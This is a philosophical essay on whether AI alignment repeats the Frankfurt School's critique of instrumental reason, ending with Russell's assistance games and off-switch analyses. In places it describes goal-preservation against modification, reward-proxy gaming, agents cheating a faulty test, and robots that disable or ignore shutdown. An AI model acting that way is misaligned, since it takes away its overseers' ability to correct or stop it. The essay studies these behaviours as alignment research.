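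The essay mentions neither Horkheimer and Adorno nor alignment research, and it fits the reconstructed objection awkwardly. Morozov says the American pragmatists came closest to describing ecological reason, whereas Horkheimer thought pragmatism made reason serve ends set from outside. Horkheimer wanted reason to judge the ends themselves, but Morozov seems to think it is enough for people to revise their ends while they work with the means. He also grants that today's language models are general and have no built-in goal, which makes them good for experiments. This weakens the first premise as applied to a finished chatbot, even if its developers trained it to optimize a score.

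Replying to Morozov in the same forum, Schneier and Sanders (2024), in *Trust Issues*, share much of his criticism of corporate control but deny that it is a reason to reject instrumental reason. They write that there is nothing wrong with solving problems and pursuing goals, and that Morozov himself used AI with the explicit goal of learning languages. The Stanford computer scientist Terry Winograd (2024), who also replied, thinks that Morozov's contrast between efficiency and play leaves out care. His example, in *Machines of Caring Grace*, is an official who understands your concern but says the rules don't allow an exception. A playful machine could be just as indifferent. Winograd mentions alignment only briefly, to say that no simple mechanism for it exists.

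In his response, *Cultivating Meaning*, Morozov said his critics had misread him. The man in the stonefield does have long-term projects and problems to solve. They come from his culture, history and society, but their exact form depends on how he interprets and reinterprets them. This is a better complaint than the one his critics answered, because it applies only to goals that nobody can revise.

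### Four ways to turn an end into a means

When people say that alignment turns ends into means, they may have any of four things in mind:

- **Fixed ends.** People settle the end in advance, and the machine reasons only about how to reach it.
- **Exchangeable values.** People put several ends on one scale, so that a gain in one can pay for a loss in another.
- **Displaced ends.** A measurement stands in for the end, and the machine improves the measurement.
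- **Useful values.** A developer gives the machine a value because having it there is useful to the developer.

Suppose a man who has spent six years on a novel asks an AI assistant whether it is ready to send to publishers. The second half has no plot, so the novel isn't ready. The developer wants the assistant to be honest.

If honesty is a fixed end, the assistant works out how to tell the man the truth and never considers whether the truth is worth his disappointment. That sounds like subjective reason, and it also describes an honest friend, who doesn't reconsider honesty every time a lie would be easier. Settling an end in advance is a fault only if nobody can reopen it when something goes wrong. Suppose the man then asks for a swindler's speech for chapter nine of his novel. An assistant with a rule against writing false sentences would refuse, but one that had learned why deception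 is wrong would write the speech, since readers of a novel know that a swindler lies. To pursue honesty well, the assistant has to keep interpreting what honesty is, as Morozov thinks people do with their own ends.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to expect the opposite from very capable machines. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its final goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from changing it. Bostrom lists four situations in which the agent might change its goal anyway. It might want others to trust its commitments, or want to satisfy or frustrate others' preferences about its goals. It might already have a goal about what kind of agent to become. Or storing part of the goal might take more resources than that part is worth. None of these situations involves the agent discovering that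 its goal was not worth pursuing, so the complaint about fixed ends is correct for such an agent.

With exchangeable values, the developer scores honesty and kindness from 0 to 10 and adds them up, counting honesty three times. A blunt, truthful answer gets 10 for honesty and 1 for kindness:

3 × 10 + 1 = 31

A reassuring answer that says the book needs only a little polish gets 8 for honesty and 9 for kindness:

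3 × 8 + 9 = 33

The assistant tells him to polish the book. If the developer gives honesty five times the weight, the truthful answer wins by 51 to 49. But with any finite weight, the assistant will still give up a little honesty for enough kindness, and many people who value honesty don't think of it as something to trade.

Angus points out that you can add apples and oranges, despite what schoolteachers say, if you count them as pieces of fruit. No rule of arithmetic tells you whether to count them that way, because that depends on what you want to know. In the same way, the developer judged that honesty and kindness were both amounts of "answer quality" before doing any calculation, and the arithmetic can't show whether that judgment was wrong.

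However, removing the score would not remove the choice between honesty and kindness. Aaron Benanav, whose alternative to capitalism gives weight to efficiency, ecology, care and free time, admits that putting care first may reduce gains in efficiency. In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, published in The Ideas Letter, Morozov mocks this list as a menu. But anyone who cares about several things sometimes has to give up some of them. The objection to a score has to be that it settles these conflicts in advance and at the same rate in every case, when the novelist may need a different answer from a dying patient.

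Displaced ends are the easiest to recognize. Graders may associate criticism with candour, so the assistant learns to criticize everything, including the good first half of the novel. It then sounds honest but is less honest than before. For a large-scale example, the musician Brian Eno, writing in Morozov's forum, blames the hostility of social media on two words, "maximize engagement" (*AI's Walking Dog*, 2024). This failure is serious, and alignment researchers study it more than any other. But it cannot support the objection's conclusion, which is about alignment that succeeds, because an assistant that merely sounds honest fails by its developer's own standard.

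Values can also be useful to the developer, who may want an honest assistant because customers pay for one they trust. Schneier and Sanders write that a handful of companies decide, in secret and for their own benefit, what values their models embody. Another contributor to the Boston Review forum imagines a company that wants more money and encodes this value into a sales bot, which talks customers into spending more.

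The developer's motive doesn't determine what the assistant is like. Parents may teach a child to be honest for their own convenience, and the child may still grow up to care about honesty. But the motive does predict where the assistant's honesty will stop. The truthful answer to the novelist might be that he should cancel his subscription and pay a human editor, and a developer that wants honesty for the sake of revenue has no reason to train for that answer. Schneier and Sanders want governments and civil society to build models as a public good, citing BLOOM, an open model from a research collaboration, and SEA-LION, which Singapore's government built for Southeast Asian languages. A public developer would not have the same reason to protect its revenue, but it could still give its assistant a fixed end, a single scale and a poor measure of honesty.

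### Whether utility is a further thing to pursue

Of the four complaints, the one about exchangeable values is closest to Horkheimer's remark that subjective reason can rank two aims only if both serve a third. If honesty and kindness both earn points, the points look like that third aim, in which case the assistant would be honest for the sake of points.

Decision theorists have a good answer to this. In their theory, a person begins with a ranking of her options, including gambles between them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if the ranking meets certain consistency conditions, each outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, so that she prefers one option to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. These numbers summarize a ranking she already has, so utility isn't a further thing that she wants.

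Suppose she would rather tell the novelist the truth than stay silent, and rather stay silent than lie. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 7 and 0. Numbers can even represent a refusal to trade honesty for kindness. If she has a limited list of possible answers and knows what each will lead to, a theorist can give every truthful answer a higher number than every lie, however kind.

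Risk makes the theory more demanding. One of the conditions, continuity, requires that some gamble between telling the truth and lying be exactly as good for her as silence. If u is 1 for the truth, 0.9 for silence and 0 for a lie, the gamble is a 90% chance of telling the truth and a 10% chance of lying:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

A woman who prefers silence to even the smallest risk of lying violates the continuity axiom, so no utility function of this kind represents her preferences. The theory therefore requires some trade-off between values, but only as a condition on her ranking, not as a third aim.

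The theorem answers the charge that utility must be a further end, but it does not answer Horkheimer's point about reason. He was asking whether a ranking could be reasonable, and the theorem starts from whatever ranking a person has. A flatterer who ranks the kind lie first can meet all its conditions. The decision theorist shows that honesty need not be a means to utility, but also confirms that the theory takes people's ends as given.

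The answer also assumes that the ranking comes before the score. In training, the score comes first and helps produce the assistant's dispositions to tell the truth or flatter. The size of the score therefore matters, unlike in decision theory, where utilities only describe a person's ranking and multiplying them all by 10 changes none of her choices, even between gambles. Multiplying every reward by 10 can greatly change an assistant's behavior, because it has the same effect as cutting the weight of the training penalty to a tenth, which made the fake review almost certain in the café example.

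It doesn't follow that the finished assistant pursues the score. A breeder can choose sheepdogs by their points at trials, and the dogs will herd sheep without knowing that points exist. Training might likewise produce an assistant that tends to tell the truth and has no internal representation of the reward. It might also produce something like the agents in Vaid's experiment that cheated to pass a faulty test. Researchers can only find out which has happened by studying the assistant. So the decision theorist's reply is false of the training process, though it may be true of the trained assistant's choices.

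### Whether an objective puts ends beyond assessment

The second premise is that anyone who gives a machine an objective treats that end as beyond rational assessment. Read literally, this is false. A family can set its thermostat to 19 degrees, argue about the gas bill and the grandmother's arthritis, and then decide on 21. The family can assess the setting even though the thermostat can't. Setting it doesn't commit them to the view that no aim can be reasonable in itself. Likewise, a developer who trains an assistant to be honest may have good reasons for choosing honesty and may change her mind after hearing better ones.

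Bostrom's paper might seem to support the premise, because it defines intelligence as "something like instrumental rationality", meaning skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Its best-known claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. For example, a superintelligent machine's final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Horkheimer and Adorno make nearly the same point when they remark that reason could be harnessed to any end.

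But Bostrom expressly limits the claim to intelligence, as distinct from rationality or reason. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. When planning ahead, this man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, and says only that the man could be superb at planning and still lack a sensitivity to "objective reason" that full rationality might require.

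The phrase means less here than it does for Horkheimer, since a person could have an objective reason to avoid pain on Tuesdays without reason being a force in nature and society. But it concerns the same question, whether an end can be unreasonable in itself, which Bostrom leaves open. He treats morality similarly, arguing that even if there are moral facts that would move every fully rational agent, a machine might plan perfectly yet lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

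He chose the narrow concept because he wanted to predict what different kinds of systems would do. A system that fails every test of wisdom or morality may still be very powerful, and he didn't want that power obscured by questions about whether the system is truly rational. Someone can use the concept of instrumental reason to describe a danger without accepting it as an account of what reason is, just as a doctor can measure how fast a tumour grows without recommending growth.

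Alignment researchers can go further and say that they fear what Horkheimer and Adorno feared. On this view, the two critical theorists are early allies of alignment, and the objection mistakes people warning about the machine for its supporters.

A critic can answer that alignment corrects the machine's goal but leaves its reasoning instrumental. Bostrom calls the problem of giving a superintelligent agent the final goal its designers want the "value-loading problem", which suggests that the agent reasons the same way whatever goal it is given. If the engineers succeed, the machine will have a better goal than counting sand, but it still won't consider whether that goal is worth pursuing. Bostrom's definition of intelligence is harmless when it is used to warn about such machines, but it becomes a design when a company sets out to build intelligence in that sense.

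Whether keeping the form does any harm depends partly on how the machine affects the people around it. Weizenbaum thought that tools shape how people see themselves, so that people who live with computers come to see their own problems as technical. If he was right, the family with the thermostat would eventually stop arguing about the temperature, and the second premise would become true of them. Weizenbaum supported this causal claim mainly with stories, such as the one about his secretary. It could be true of some uses of AI and false of others. For example, the novelist may start to argue about what makes a plot if an assistant gives him its reasons, but a score out of ten may end the discussion.

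Another difficulty is that the word "succeeds" in the conclusion has two meanings. It can mean that a machine does what people currently want. Alignment in this sense could succeed completely for a government that wants to persecute a minority, and the objection would be right that nothing in the technique provides a reason against the persecution. "Succeeds" can also mean that the machine pursues ends worth pursuing. Nobody could know that alignment had succeeded in this second sense without assessing the ends, so anyone who aims at it has already rejected the view that ends cannot be assessed.

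## Whether the criticism of instrumental reason is itself sound

The objection's third premise is that reason which treats its ends as given is the formalized reason Horkheimer and Adorno criticized. Its fourth is that such reason is defective and tends toward domination. Both premises depend on how much of reason Horkheimer and Adorno meant to condemn. If they rejected all reasoning from goals to means, their criticism would apply to planning a bus timetable as much as to an advanced AI system, and it would be hard to take seriously.

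### How much of reason they condemn

Suppose a town council buys software to plan its buses and sets it to maximize passengers per hour of driving. Most routes carry about 40 people an hour. The Sunday bus to the cemetery carries 6, so the software drops it. Working out how to carry more people with the same buses is instrumental reasoning, and Horkheimer did not object to it as one part of thinking.

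In the closing chapter of *Eclipse of Reason*, which the Institute for Social Ecology's essay quotes, Horkheimer denies that subjective and objective reason are two independent ways of thinking. He writes that the conflict between them is real, but that philosophy should "foster a mutual critique" and so help reconcile them, rather than stubbornly play one against the other. Such a critique would require a priest who claims to know what the town is for to explain how he knows, and a planner who counts passengers to explain why passengers are the thing to count.

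*Reason Against Itself*, Horkheimer's December 1946 lecture to the American Philosophical Association, ruled out a return to the older philosophy: "There is no intellectual way back." His example was Voltaire, who accepted Locke's theory of knowledge but also held that God had given people a universal principle of reason, as he gave feathers to birds. Horkheimer thought Voltaire could not keep both, since the universal principle was as open to criticism as the gods had been. He also thought no one could revive such beliefs at will. People who no longer found them credible could hold them only as fanatics, which he thought had just happened in Germany. He wanted enlightenment to go forward, whatever paradoxes it led to.

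He criticizes what happens when people recognize only calculation as reason. The lecture describes a division of labour in which science supplies the means to any end, religion defines human aims, and people fight over them through politics. A scholar who protests against the use of his findings speaks "as a citizen, not as a scientist". The scholar cannot believe that the idea of truth in his research might also apply to society's ultimate decisions.

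So giving a machine an objective amounts to what Horkheimer and Adorno criticized only if nothing else counts as a reason. A widow might tell the council that a town ought to let people without cars visit their dead. If the transport officer replies that the same money would pay for a second school bus, they are arguing about what buses are for, and the software's figure is one consideration among several. If he instead says that he understands how she feels and invites her to submit passenger numbers, then only the objective counts as a reason, even though the software hasn't changed.

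The third premise is therefore true of only some uses of an objective, and an engineer cannot tell which by reading the code. The officer's attitude doesn't settle it either. If every council rents its software from one supplier and none can change what the software maximizes, the bus will not run even if he agrees completely with the widow.

The cause of this narrowing is harder to establish. The Institute for Social Ecology holds that social domination corrupted reason, and the best evidence for this view comes from *Eclipse of Reason*. Horkheimer attributes the change to "a world of means rather than of ends" to the way production developed. He also writes that people's urge to extend their power comes from the structure of society and not directly from their own nature. On this reading, people would have to stop dominating nature, one another and themselves at the same time. Horkheimer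 thought they could do so only through solidarity, and that individuals who each pursue self-preservation on their own will fail to preserve even themselves.

Other passages support the opposite reading. In their preface, Horkheimer and Adorno call the tendency toward self-destruction "inherent in rationality from the first". In *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer writes that the disease of reason is that it originated in the human urge to dominate nature. The Institute for Social Ecology's essay calls its own reading partly one-sided and says that *Dialectic of Enlightenment* flatly contradicts itself on several crucial questions.

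The passages are consistent if every society so far has rested on domination, because society could then have damaged reason from the start. But nobody could test that claim by comparing societies, since there would be no free one to compare. The essay makes a good case that Horkheimer and Adorno believed a better kind of reason was possible, but it gives much less evidence that they were right.

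### Habermas's objection

Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who had been Adorno's assistant in Frankfurt, thought Horkheimer and Adorno's criticism destroyed its own foundations. He argued in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985) that they reduce all reason to instrumental reason. Instrumental reason, he wrote, abolishes the distinction between "what claims validity and what is useful for self-preservation" (quoted in Heller, *The Dialectic of Utility*, 2025).

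If all reason were only a tool for survival, a good argument would be only one that helps somebody survive, and the arguments in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* would have no claim to be sound. Yet Horkheimer and Adorno want readers to accept those arguments because they are sound. Habermas calls this a performative contradiction, in which what a speaker says conflicts with what she does in saying it, as when someone announces aloud that she is not speaking.

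He also has a simpler complaint, that the book ignores what reason has achieved in science, society and art. This is fair, since *Dialectic of Enlightenment* discusses science as mastery at length but says very little about what scientists have discovered.

*Eclipse of Reason* faces a similar problem, which the philosopher Georg Lohmann posed as a dilemma (Shea 2021, *Postmetaphysical Conundrums*). Horkheimer describes how modern thought put an end to metaphysics, the attempt to know the ultimate structure of reality. If he condemns instrumental reason on metaphysical grounds, he refutes his own account of how those grounds disappeared, but if he has no such grounds, he is only expressing a dislike.

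Horkheimer's essays of the 1930s, as Shea presents them, suggest a way out. Horkheimer rejects both final truth and the view that every theory is merely subjective. He borrows from Hegel the idea of determinate negation, in which the failure of a concept shows specifically what the concept left out. Shea's example is the Republican Party in the United States, which misjudged the electorate in 2012. The election proved the party wrong, and the size and shape of the error also pointed toward a better picture of the voters. A social critic can work in the same way. The widow, for example, can show what the measure of passengers per hour leaves out without having a theory of the ideal town.

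Shea argues that by the time of *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer was relying on a more ambitious form of thinking, based on the gap between concepts and their objects. This gets him past Lohmann's dilemma. But he treats this form of thinking as valid for all times, which turns it into another metaphysical doctrine, whereas his earlier essays had allowed only provisional principles.

Horkheimer also has a more modest basis for criticism, the concern with suffering that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces through every period of his work. In *Eclipse of Reason* he says philosophy should put what oppressed people have done into language that others will hear, and in a late note he writes that nobody can form a positive idea of the good, except as the attempt to abolish evil. A person can recognize a famine as bad without knowing what the best society would be. But a concern with suffering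 settles little beyond such obvious evils, since the officer with his school bus and the widow with her cemetery are both trying to relieve somebody's hardship.

Defenders of *Dialectic of Enlightenment* mostly deny that its criticism of reason is total. Heller summarizes two such defenses. Amy Allen argues that, for Horkheimer and Adorno, reason is inescapably entangled with domination but is also more than domination, so it can reflect on itself. Martin Shuster argues that people can notice when their concepts don't fully capture the world. The book's preface partly supports these defenses. In it, Horkheimer and Adorno admit that they beg the question in being so sure that freedom needs enlightenment thinking, and they call on enlightenment to reflect on its own tendency to regress, which would be pointless if reason could only calculate. The Institute for Social Ecology's essay criticizes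 Habermas more sharply, calling the demand for a foundation beyond criticism a wish for a purity that nobody can have in present society.

This defence answers the charge of contradiction. A judge in a corrupt court system can write an honest report on its corruption, as long as the corruption isn't complete. But the defence also makes the objection to alignment harder to prove. If reason and domination are entangled but not identical, showing that a machine reasons instrumentally doesn't show that it helps anyone dominate others. The critic has to find the domination in the particular case. Heller adds that Allen and Shuster explain how a person might see through the damage to reason, but leave open how a whole society could avoid it.

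### Communicative reason

Habermas looked for reason in conversation, whereas Horkheimer and Adorno had mostly considered how a mind relates to objects. *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) argues that someone who makes a serious statement to another person implicitly claims that it is true, that it fits norms both can accept, and that she means it. The listener can challenge any of these claims, and the speaker is then obliged to give a reason.

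Suppose the transport officer says the council should cut the Sunday bus because hardly anyone uses it. The widow can answer that this is false, because he counted passengers in January, when the cemetery road floods. She can answer that it's wrong to strand people without cars, however few they are. Or she can answer that he doesn't believe his own argument, and that the council wants to sell the depot. Only the first answer concerns passenger numbers, but they can argue about all three, and either of them may change their mind.

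Habermas uses the term "communicative reason" for the reasoning people do when they try to reach agreement by giving reasons that others are free to reject. It applies to ends as well as means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists his major projects as a social theory and discourse theories of morality and of law and democracy. In his moral theory, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a reasoned discussion. The "Habermas Machine", an AI system that drafts statements for groups of people who disagree, is named after him.

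Habermas gives instrumental reason a legitimate place, because a modern society could not function if people had to talk everything through. A passenger who buys a ticket doesn't need to agree with the driver about anything, because money coordinates them. Administrative power coordinates people in a similar way when an office issues a pass. Habermas calls the parts of society that run like this the system, and contrasts them with the lifeworld, the shared background of family life, schooling, culture and public debate, where people have to understand one another.

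Habermas thinks harm comes when money and administration take over areas that depend on such understanding, which he calls the colonization of the lifeworld. A council would be doing this if it replaced its public meetings with a program that inferred residents' wishes from ticket sales. Even if the program inferred them accurately, the widow would have no occasion to say why the cemetery matters, and nobody would have to answer her. If Habermas is right, the fourth premise should be rewritten to say that instrumental reason isn't defective in itself but leads toward domination where it replaces an exchange of reasons that people need.

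Adorno would not have accepted the division this requires. As the Institute for Social Ecology's essay points out, he held that reason is one, so its dominating and reconciling sides always exist together and nobody can protect a purely communicative area from the rest. This objection has some merit. Council meetings have budgets, agendas and limited time, and people bargain in them as much as they argue.

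Horkheimer and Adorno would also distrust the agreement, because they thought that mass culture shapes what people want before anyone asks them. Habermas can reply that his standard is what people could accept in free discussion, and that showing an agreement was manipulated already involves giving reasons. His standard is harder to apply to those who cannot take part in discussion at all, such as infants, animals and people not yet born.

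Adorno's alternative to instrumental reason was largely a theory of art. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Habermas and the Light of Reason* ranks it with communicative reason as one of the two most powerful responses to the collapse of metaphysical reason and Hegel's theory of history. Adorno valued artworks partly because they are useless in a society that judges everything by its use. But art in his sense has no social function, as Heller observes, so it cannot serve as a model for organizing a society.

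### Usefulness, refusal and design

Heller thinks Horkheimer and Adorno gave up on usefulness too quickly. They reduce it to applicability, so that a thing is useful when people have made it available to do with as they like. He finds a richer idea in Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), which describes a group (*Trupp*) whose members care for themselves by being useful to others. Each member is sometimes at the others' disposal and sometimes refuses to accommodate them.

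Horkheimer and Adorno cite the same *Trupp* to illustrate their view that enlightenment ends in a uniform herd like the Hitler Youth. Heller found in the Grimms' dictionary that in Hegel's time the word meant a group of animals or people and had no prominent military sense. He admits that Hegel's tone is ironic and that Hegel expects the arrangement to fail. In Hegel's story, an individual comes to see the network of mutual service as an object in front of him, then takes it for a part of himself, and finally imposes his will on everyone else. This is how Hegel explains the Terror in the French Revolution. Heller concludes that the fault lay in the individual's illusion that the world was wholly available to him, not in usefulness itself.

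Suppose that after the Sunday bus stops running, a neighbour starts driving the widow to the cemetery. She is using him as a means of transport, but she isn't dominating him, because he can say he is busy this week. It would be different if she could compel him, or if he had come to feel he had no right to refuse. Heller's positive account depends on this power to withdraw. It does not require the person helped to return the help equally, since she may help someone else.

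He concedes that he goes beyond Hegel, who describes enlightened people's relation to nature as one-sided exploitation. His reading of Hegel is strained, but his point about refusal doesn't depend on it. A person can serve someone else's end and still be free, as long as they can refuse or have a say in the terms.

Heller also disputes that history had to go as it did. Horkheimer and Adorno present enlightenment as a continuation of myth, since both are attempts to master nature for self-preservation. He replies that people performing a ritual imitate nature's movements in the hope of influencing them, whereas industry takes natural processes apart and uses them. He concludes that industry was something new, and infers that people could have avoided it. This inference is weak, because a new development can also be unavoidable.

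Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology who studied with the Frankfurt School member Herbert Marcuse, has a better argument against inevitability because he uses actual machines as his cases. He criticizes Habermas for treating technology as neutral within its own sphere. In Feenberg's view, efficiency rarely determines a design, because several versions of a device would usually work, and social interests help decide which one engineers build. Once that choice becomes a technical standard, people mistake it for a purely technical decision.

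One of his examples is the steamboat boiler. Regulation was first proposed in 1816, but effective regulation didn't begin until 1852, and in between, explosions on American steamboats killed or injured more than 5,000 people. Builders could have made safer boilers earlier, at a higher price. Engineers now consider thick walls and safety valves part of what a boiler is, and they don't see including them as trading efficiency for ethics.

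Users can change a technology too. The French telephone company introduced Minitel, a network of home terminals, in the early 1980s to distribute information, and its users turned it into a way to send each other messages.

If Feenberg is right, the council's software already contains answers to questions about ends. Somebody decided that a commuter with a car counts the same as a widow without one, and that driving time is what to minimize. The council could have the software count trips that people can't make any other way, or show the trade-offs in each timetable, and it would be no worse as software. This counts equally against the fatalism in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* and against an engineer who says that the objective is a purely technical matter.

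Feenberg accepts that all technology begins by isolating a few useful properties of a thing, and he relies on later design to fit the result back into a fuller human setting. His work offers no answer to someone who objects to any reduction of a town's needs to measurable quantities.

### Whether reason ever set ends

Two centuries before Horkheimer, David Hume denied that reason could judge ends at all. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argues that reason discovers facts and the relations between ideas, and that neither moves anyone to act without some desire. He writes that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions," and that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

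Horkheimer argues that reason lost the power to determine people's ends. A follower of Hume can reply that reason never had this power and that people only stopped believing it did. On this view, reason's inability to determine what people want is no more a defect than an eye's inability to hear. It doesn't follow that every moral judgment is as good as any other, since Hume based morality on sympathy, which people correct by taking a more general point of view.

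In his discussion of Voltaire, Horkheimer concedes that criticism was bound by its own logic to dissolve the old doctrines, but he does not accept that calculation is all that can remain.

Some later philosophers have defended reasoning about ends by looking at how people deliberate. They start from Aristotle's remark that people deliberate about what contributes to an end and not about the end itself, as a doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. Aurel Kolnai, in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962), and David Wiggins, in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975–76), pointed out that many ends are too vague to pursue until someone decides what would count as achieving them. A woman who retires and wants to make good use of her time can't look for means until she works out whether a good use would be learning the cello, looking after her grandson or something she hasn't thought of. She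 is then reasoning about her end.

Henry Richardson, in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), describes how people can reason about final ends. They make an end more specific, check whether the result fits with everything else they care about, and revise whatever seems least defensible, sometimes giving up the end they started with.

The council has to reason in the same way. It wants to serve the town, but it can't calculate whether that includes taking six people to the cemetery. The councillors may start out thinking the bus is for getting people to work. After listening to the widow, they may decide it is also for helping people without cars take part in the life of the town, and this may lead them to reconsider the route to the swimming pool. They would then have changed their end for reasons they can explain.

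A Humean will answer that the councillors only discovered what they already cared about. The widow's speech appealed to a sympathy they already had, and it would not have moved a council of psychopaths. This may be right. Such deliberation provides no argument against a person whose repellent ends fit together perfectly, so it supplies less than Horkheimer wanted.

But it is enough to support an objection to alignment. Hume's followers have as much reason as Plato's to mind that the councillors would have kept pursuing the wrong thing if nobody had been able to argue with them, whether they formed a new end or uncovered an old desire.

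### The objection that survives

The objection therefore does not depend on the claim that people once knew the true ends of life through reason, or that calculation always leads to domination. It still applies to a design that prevents the people concerned from using reason to criticize ends.

A developer can block criticism of an end without forbidding anyone to speak. This happens when the criticism never reaches a person who could change the end, or when people stop making it because a machine seems to have settled the matter. Postponing criticism is different from blocking it. An ambulance crew should not debate its priorities at the roadside, as long as somebody can debate them the following week.

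Criticism in this sense requires reasons. A user who clicks a thumbs-down button records that she disliked an answer, but she cannot use it to say that the system is pursuing the wrong goal, and the developer does not have to reply. The people concerned include everyone the system affects, not only its owners and users. The widow, for example, is affected by the planning software but never uses it. The test does not determine how far this group extends or how much power each member should have. People would have to argue out those political questions.

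The test also doesn't require the machine to reason about ends. The bus planner could pass even if it only calculates, provided the council makes the objective public, answers complaints about it and changes it when the complaints are good. A machine that reflected subtly on ends could still fail if people's arguments no longer affected what it did.

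## Machines that are uncertain about human preferences

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks AI research went wrong when it defined intelligence as skill at achieving whatever objective people supply. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, argues that people can't necessarily articulate their values and needs, so engineers should build machines that respond to values nobody has written down. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes three principles:

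1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is uncertain at first what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Designing machines to be uncertain about human preferences is alignment research's most direct reply to the objection, because the machine never receives a final list of ends. The design also removes the need for a separate rule that robots protect their own existence, like the one in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Russell's machine should keep itself running only as long as people are better off with it than without it.

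### The assistance game

The mathematics appeared before the book, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The paper starts from a technique in which a computer watches someone act and infers what reward the person is pursuing. Used naively, the technique gives a robot that same reward to pursue. A robot that watched people get coffee in the morning would then try to get coffee for itself, when it should make coffee for them.

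Their solution is a game for two players, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment, and both receive the same reward:

reward = R(s, h, r; θ)

Here, s is the state of the world, h and r are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ (theta) stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each value θ might have and revises these probabilities after each human action. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward given these probabilities.

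Both players gain when the robot learns, so the human has a reason to teach it. In one of the paper's examples, a woman makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, and a robot that has watched her then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49, working alone she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would infer that she probably prefers staples by a wide margin and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. She does better to make one of each, which is worth only 1.00 but leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50.

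### Why doubt makes a machine accept correction

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same idea to work out when a machine has an incentive to let someone turn it off. For example, a man might ask a robot to clear his late mother's flat, and the robot might find a box of letters. It then has three options: throw the box out at once, bypassing his off switch; switch itself off; or tell him its plan and wait for him to either let it go ahead or turn it off.

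Throwing out the box is worth +10 if he would be glad to see it go and −12 if he would want the letters. The robot puts the probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−12) = 1.2

Switching off is worth 0. If the man never makes mistakes, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is the best choice because the person stops the robot exactly when it would have done harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with such a person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the act is good or bad. The robot needs only to treat his decision as information about what he wants, so it doesn't need a rule of obedience. If a loose wire turned the robot off at random half the time, the shutdowns would be unrelated to what he wants, and leaving the switch connected would be worth only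 0.6, half of what the robot gets by acting.

People do make mistakes, however. If he gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, waiting is worth

0.6 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.1 × (−12) = 4.92

which is still far better than acting alone. The picture changes as the robot becomes more confident:

| Probability that the act is good | Act at once | Switch off | Wait for someone who never errs | Wait for someone who errs 10% of the time |
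|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −10.9 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 0 | 6 | 4.92 |
| 95% | 8.9 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.49 |

At 95%, the robot does better by throwing out the box than by asking a man who errs one time in ten. The threshold is about 91.5%. If he erred only 1% of the time, it would be about 99.2%, so a more reliable person keeps control up to a higher threshold but can still lose it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern in a subtler model, in which people err less when more is at stake. They think it is sometimes right for the robot not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

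A designer can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless to them. The loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot can learn only from the off switch. If it had other sources of information, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide by itself.

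In the calculation, whether the robot defers to the man depends entirely on how much his answer improves the result. Most people would say that he should decide what happens to his mother's letters because they are his mother's, even if a robot could predict his wishes better than he can, but the game doesn't represent that reason.

### When the model is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) treats some loss of obedience as a benefit. A self-driving car should yield to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who turns on manual mode by accident. The paper proves that a robot with a correct model of people does at least as well on average by inferring what they want as by following every order. The best robot would obey every order only if people always gave the best one. In the paper's simulations, the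 robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only optimal orders.

These results depend on the robot's model including everything people care about. When Milli and colleagues left some of it out, the robot obeyed too little and could do worse than one that followed every order. Adding irrelevant considerations made it obey more than it needed to, but it still did better than the robot that always obeyed. They advise designers to err toward richer models and more obedience. They also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how many of them, considered separately, fit its model. If many don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying.

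Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, described a simpler mistake that can do more harm, in which a robot's programmers get one sign wrong. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it yields either 2 or −50. A safe action yields 1. In 10% of cases, the programmers type a plus instead of the minus. The faulty robot then calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54 and beats the safe action either way. The robot is uncertain about θ, as Russell recommends, but nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice, so it ignores orders to take the safe action or shut down.

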